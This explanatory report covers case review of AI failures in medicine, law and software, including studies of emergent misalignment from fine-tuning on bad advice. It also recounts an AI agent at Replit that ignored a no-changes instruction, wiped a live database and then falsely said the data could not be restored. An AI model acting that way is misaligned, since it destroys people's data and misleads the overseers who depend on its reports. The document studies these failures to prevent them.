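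Later experiments have confirmed that medical advice is a risky subject. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and that stopping the training early often prevented it. Reckless medical advice caused misalignment in all 12, and stopping early prevented it only if the model had also learned much less of the task. However, some of the test questions concerned human safety, so the medical result partly measures the behaviour the models were trained to show. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful.

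In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice 168 questions outside medicine, eight times each, and 26.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Such percentages are hard to compare between experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

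A few hundred bad examples may be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on only a random 5 per cent of those examples, about 295, had at least as large an effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, a similar number of wrong answers mixed with 5,700 correct ones produced no measurable misalignment. A few wrong labels in a large, mostly correct training set are therefore much less worrying than a small file of failures that someone trains on by mistake.

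Epifano's main experiment began with a set of 6,849 bad medical answers and the same number of ordinary chats. It compared the effect of deleting some of the bad answers with that of replacing them with correct answers to the same questions. For 56 general questions, the table gives the share of coherent answers that an AI judge called misaligned.

| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
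|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting half the bad answers halved the problem, while deleting them barely helped. The difference at 10 per cent could be due to chance, since Epifano trained each version only three times. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit, which suggests that the improvement came from the correct content. Correct answers to new medical questions also helped, but seemingly less than corrections to the original ones.

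These results favour the kind of material a case review produces, in which an expert writes the right answer to a request the model got wrong. They come from deliberately poisoned datasets and fairly small open models, so the benefit for a commercial medical tool could be quite different.

Developers can also repair a model that training has damaged. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After a short round of training on correct health advice, only 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on secure code worked about as well on the general questions and was better at stopping the model from writing insecure code. Epifano likewise found that corrections repaired a medical model better than the same amount of ordinary chat. Developers should still test every retrained medical model on questions unrelated to medicine,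 to find any problems that need repair.

### Getting the cases from the hospital to the developer

The American privacy law HIPAA restricts what a hospital can send. A hospital can comply by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most addresses, provided it doesn't know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. It can also have a qualified expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Identifiers are hard to remove from free text, and an unusual combination of illnesses can identify a patient. An invented patient with the same missing frequency and misleading label avoids most of these problems, but is useful only if the model still makes the error.

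Privacy protections also keep developers from learning about failures on their own. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI does not train on clinicians' conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, and that clinicians need a business associate agreement to enter patient data. HIPAA requires this contract with companies that handle such data. These protections are good for patients, but the developer may never see a dangerous answer unless the hospital reports it.

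The hospital should build the cases from ordinary records to protect legal privilege, and its contract should state what the vendor may do with them. The hospital might let the vendor train on some cases for the benefit of all the vendor's customers and use others only for testing. In return, the hospital could ask for the test results of each new version and the right to share them with other hospitals.

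Vendors that build on another company's model can't retrain it freely, but they can change their own system prompt, add checks, and sometimes fine-tune a copy through the developer's service. When the developer retires that model, the vendor has to repeat the fine-tuning on the replacement, which may respond differently. The regression tests remain useful because the vendor can run them on any model, so they are probably the most lasting contribution a hospital can make.

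If the tool counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review a significant change before the manufacturer releases it. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

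A plan for a refill tool could allow periodic retraining on reviewed cases. It might require every new version to pass the stored methotrexate tests, query no more than a set share of safe refills, and do at least as well as the old version on a fresh random sample. The plan could also specify how the manufacturer would tell hospitals about each update and withdraw it if something went wrong.

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for a tool that renews prescriptions couldn't allow it to start choosing new drugs. Case reviews may also reveal failures that nobody foresaw when writing the plan, and a significant change to correct one could still need a new application. For tools that don't count as devices, the FDA doesn't review updates, and a hospital's own regression tests may be the only outside check.

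## Case review of AI in law and software

Lawyers and programmers also use AI tools that make mistakes, but they work under different rules from doctors and keep different records. Case review can work in their professions only under four conditions:

- failures become visible
- reviewers can recover the facts
- people can speak safely
- someone can change the system

Hospitals meet all four only in part. Law is weakest on safe speech, and software is strongest on recovering the facts.

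### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these decisions or misreport them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the best-known public database of court rulings on such errors. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. It had been 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

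The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the latest drop may be due to delay, because courts can take months to rule on a bad brief. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. If that is right, developers have reduced a common and easily checked error without law firms having to review their cases one by one.

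The database also shows that courts often do not find out which AI tool was used. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the version available on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In 466 of the lawyers' cases, or 79 per cent, the entry gave the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and nobody can report a fault to the developer of an unknown product.

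Court cases invented by AI are unusually easy to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for them, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so. Judges increasingly expect lawyers to make this check. ABA Journal reports that judges have at least twice refused to award legal fees or other relief to lawyers who failed to point out their opponents' AI errors.

Other legal errors are harder to find:

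| Error | How to check it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Search for it | Opponent, judge or software |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the text of the decision | Opponent, judge or software |
| Real case that doesn't support the argument | Read the decision | A lawyer who knows the subject |
| Bad advice that never reaches a court | Repeat the research | Possibly nobody |

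Judges can miss even easy errors at first. In 2025, Judge Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities cited in a brief, then looked them up and found they didn't exist. *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* quotes him as saying that he almost included them in a judicial order, which in medicine would be a near miss.

Tools made for lawyers also make these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The study's definition of a hallucination included citing real sources that didn't support the answer, and a federal appeals court has since endorsed that definition. Current tools may well do better, but they may also make errors that a search for the case name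 would not reveal. According to *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations*, the court noted that newer tools may present an argument as the judge's ruling when the judge rejected it.

Bad advice may never be discovered. Suppose an AI tool wrongly tells a lawyer that a client's old employment contract bars her from joining a competitor. The lawyer passes this on, and the client turns down the job. No opponent reads the advice, no judge rules on it, and the client has no reason to suspect it was wrong. Charlotin notes that his database doesn't track even the full number of fake citations in court filings, so it can't measure how often AI gives lawyers bad advice.

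### A Delaware sanction

On 22 January 2026, the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law.

The partner who had signed the brief admitted the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise it and had not verified the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version, which only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. It still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies, although that decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit. The partner also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

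The judge, Lori Will, replied that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. Her July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al. (Will, 2026)*, required a sworn timeline showing how the partner had used the tool, who had entered the prompts and how the output got into the brief. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, whether any lawyer had checked the cited text, and why the false statements remained after the correction. The firm had to describe its AI policy, how it had told staff about the policy, and what safeguards it had or planned.

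A hospital review group would ask much the same questions. But the order didn't require the prompts and outputs themselves or the version of the tool. It also came more than five months after the brief, by which time a provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted them.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but the partner did not verify the authorities himself or recheck the citations after their review. The firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

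On 13 November Will ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because of its policy and training. The partner had already completed several courses and helped run the firm's own, so she didn't order him to take another.

Policies and training are among the weakest corrective actions in the hierarchy that hospitals use, and here they failed to stop the error. If they are enough to protect a firm from sanctions, other firms have less reason to pay for something stronger, such as software that blocks the filing of a brief until a second lawyer has linked every citation to the passage that supports it. Any later edit to a cited part of the brief could cancel the approval.

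### What other firms changed

Other firms have mostly responded with more checking and training. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised for AI errors that a rival firm had caught in a bankruptcy filing (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell's own review had missed them, along with other errors that seemed at least partly human. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that the firm investigated how the errors had happened and rechecked all its filings in the matter. It found no more AI errors but found some clerical ones. The firm's letter to the judge didn't name the AI tool (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*), so other firms couldn't learn which product to check.

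Another American firm, Buchalter, promised to educate its lawyers about the misuse of AI. A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm, but Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) gives few details of what these had to include. Rechecking every filing in a case is a thorough way to find existing errors, but it doesn't prevent new ones. Clear procedures would be a strong correction only if software enforced them.

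### Why lawyers have reason to keep quiet

A lawyer who admits to an AI error may face a fine, suspension and public embarrassment, though courts treat candour as a reason for leniency. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), two lawyers in an asylum case had filed a brief with fabricated citations and quotations. They blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, but eventually conceded that it probably was. The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief.

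This gives lawyers a good reason to be honest once someone has caught them, but less reason to report a fake citation they find in an old brief that nobody has questioned. The Ninth Circuit expects them to tell the court and the opposing side immediately, but offers no assurance about the penalty. Rodriguez (2026), a law professor who examined court decisions on AI citations, argues that sanctions have been inconsistent and have failed to deter lawyers.

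Sanctions can also encourage a firm to blame one person. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that Buchalter avoided sanctions after one of its lawyers took responsibility and the firm promised training. The lawyer may well have been at fault, but a case review would also examine why nobody else at the firm checked the citations.

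Client confidentiality is a separate obstacle. A hospital can often describe a drug error without identifying the patient, whereas the facts of a merger or a divorce may identify the client even without a name. If a firm shares a confidential memo with outside reviewers, the client could also lose the right to keep it out of court. Law firms have no equivalent of the federal protection for hospitals' safety discussions, although a conversation with the firm's own lawyer may be privileged.

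Confidentiality can require a firm to delete evidence that a case review would need. Potomac Law's *The CEOs Chatbot History At Trial* (2026) describes a Colorado ruling that a firm may use AI with confidential material from a lawsuit only if its contract with the AI provider forbids training on the material, prevents its disclosure to others and guarantees deletion on demand. These terms protect the people whose secrets are in the files, but a firm that had the material deleted before reviewing an error might never find out what the tool had produced. A firm could keep its own secure copy for a fixed period, if the court's order allowed it.

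### Blameless postmortems in software

Software engineers have a practice much like the morbidity and mortality conference. After an outage or another serious failure, they write a blameless postmortem, a review that explains what happened without treating anyone's mistake as the final cause. In 2012, John Allspaw described the version used at the online marketplace Etsy. He borrowed the idea of just culture from safety research, including Dekker's work, and wanted engineers to be able to describe their actions in detail without fear of punishment.

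Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) sets out what a postmortem should contain: the incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, the causes and the follow-up actions. Teams agree in advance what will trigger one, such as any loss of data, an outage above a certain length, or a failure of the monitoring system, even if an engineer noticed the problem in time. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as possible. Engineers who join the company years later can search its postmortems, whereas a hospital conference usually teaches the people who attend.

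Reconstructing a failure is usually easier in software than in medicine. Programmers keep code in version control, which records every change, who made it and when, and lets them restore an earlier version. An AI coding agent, which can edit files and run commands by itself, can leave a log of each command. Engineers can copy the system as it was before the failure, give the agent the same task 20 times and count how often it repeats the mistake, without endangering anyone.

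### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

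The agent's false statement about recovery is a good reason to check the logs and backups before asking the model what happened. Lemkin had also relied on a written instruction, a weak safeguard because the agent could still delete the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly within days and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Separating the databases is a strong correction, because an agent working on the development copy can't delete live data even if it ignores an instruction. Easier restoration only limits the damage, but it would also help after a human error. Replit could make all these changes without retraining a model.

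A company can still dispute whether its AI agent caused an incident. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying an engineer's access settings were too broad, and said it had since required a second person to review access to live systems. The agent and the settings could both have contributed, so a reviewer using tool-in-loop attribution would examine the agent's choice of action as well as the permissions that allowed it.

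Blameless postmortems also miss some failures, because they start only after someone notices a problem. Outages and lost data are obvious, but a security flaw in an agent's code may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Experts can look for such flaws in a random sample of the agent's accepted code.

Engineers may speak freely inside a company that keeps its promise not to punish them, but the public sees only what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update was unusually detailed, and no general rule requires other companies to publish as much. Lemkin's case became widely known largely because he described it online as it happened. A small business that lost its customer records might restore a backup and tell nobody.

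### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has a way to share such warnings between competitors. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

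The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System more than two million reports.

NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the sender's name, which the sender can later use to prove that they filed a report. If the analysts see a hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can correct it.

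The FAA may find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. This waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. Pilots, unlike lawyers at present, therefore have a practical reason to report an honest mistake even if nobody else noticed it.

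As in hospitals, the number of reports the scheme receives doesn't show how often a problem occurs. NASA can't order an airline or manufacturer to change anything, and it can't ask a sender further questions once it has removed their name.

### What each profession lacks

| Condition | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures become visible | Invented citations usually, bad advice rarely | Outages usually, hidden flaws often not |
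| Reviewers can recover the facts | Often not, because firms may not keep or disclose the AI record | Usually, if the company keeps logs and backups |
| People can speak safely | Seldom, because of sanctions and confidentiality | Often within a company, less often outside it |
| Someone can change the system | Firms control their procedures but seldom the AI tool | Companies control permissions and code but often not the model |

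The legal profession most needs a safe way to report errors. A neutral body, such as a university, could collect accounts of AI mistakes, remove details that identify clients, and warn other firms and the tool's developer. Courts and licensing bodies could agree to waive fines and suspensions for lawyers who promptly report an honest mistake, with exceptions for deliberate deception and repeated carelessness.

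Lawyers would still have to tell the court and the client before claiming this protection, because a false citation can mislead a judge until someone corrects it. When a pilot reports a near miss, the danger has usually passed. The scheme would be harder to set up than aviation's, where one regulator could offer the waiver. In American law, many courts can impose sanctions, and each state has its own disciplinary system.

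To find bad advice, a firm could, with clients' consent, have a second lawyer repeat the research for a random sample of AI-assisted advice without seeing the original answer. This would be expensive, so the firm might start with advice that clients are about to act on, when a correction can still help them. The firm would also need to log each use of the AI tool so that the second lawyer could trace errors to their source.

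Software companies mostly need to look for failures that cause no outage and to share what they learn. Random checks of accepted code would help find hidden flaws. Customers could require vendors, by contract, to disclose any case in which an agent deleted data or exceeded its permissions, and to identify other customers who might face the same risk. A confidential scheme like NASA's could collect reports from engineers whose employers would rather not publish them. Companies can restrict an agent's access to live data before any of these measures are in place, and the Replit case suggests they should do so before the agent makes its first mistake.
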